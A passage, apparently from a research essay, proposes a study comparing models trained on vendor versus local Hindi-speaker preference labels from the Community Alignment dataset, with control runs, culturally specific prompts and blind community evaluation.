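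Such a study could start from Community Alignment, which includes 2,582 prompts that at least ten vendor-recruited annotators labelled, with their individual choices preserved. A university or community organisation in northern India could recruit local Hindi speakers to rank the same responses to the Hindi prompts. The researchers would then train two copies of one model, changing only the labels. They would also need to train two more copies on random halves of the vendor's labels, to see how much models differ when the source is the same.

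The overall effect could be small even if the source matters a lot on some questions. If the two pools chose the same response for 80% of 5,000 pairs, the two models' training data would differ on only 1,000 pairs, and many of those differences might concern tone or length. The everyday prompts in Community Alignment are also poorly suited to revealing local knowledge. Researchers would do better to add prompts about presents, funerals and visits to relatives, and to make sure that at least one response to each gives the locally appropriate answer.

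A separate panel from the community should then compare the two models' answers without knowing which is which. The Aya results are a good reason not to rely on an LLM judge alone, since GPT-4 missed much of the harm that native speakers reported. A judge that was never trained on the clock taboo could score the two models as equal even when training on the local labels had fixed the problem.
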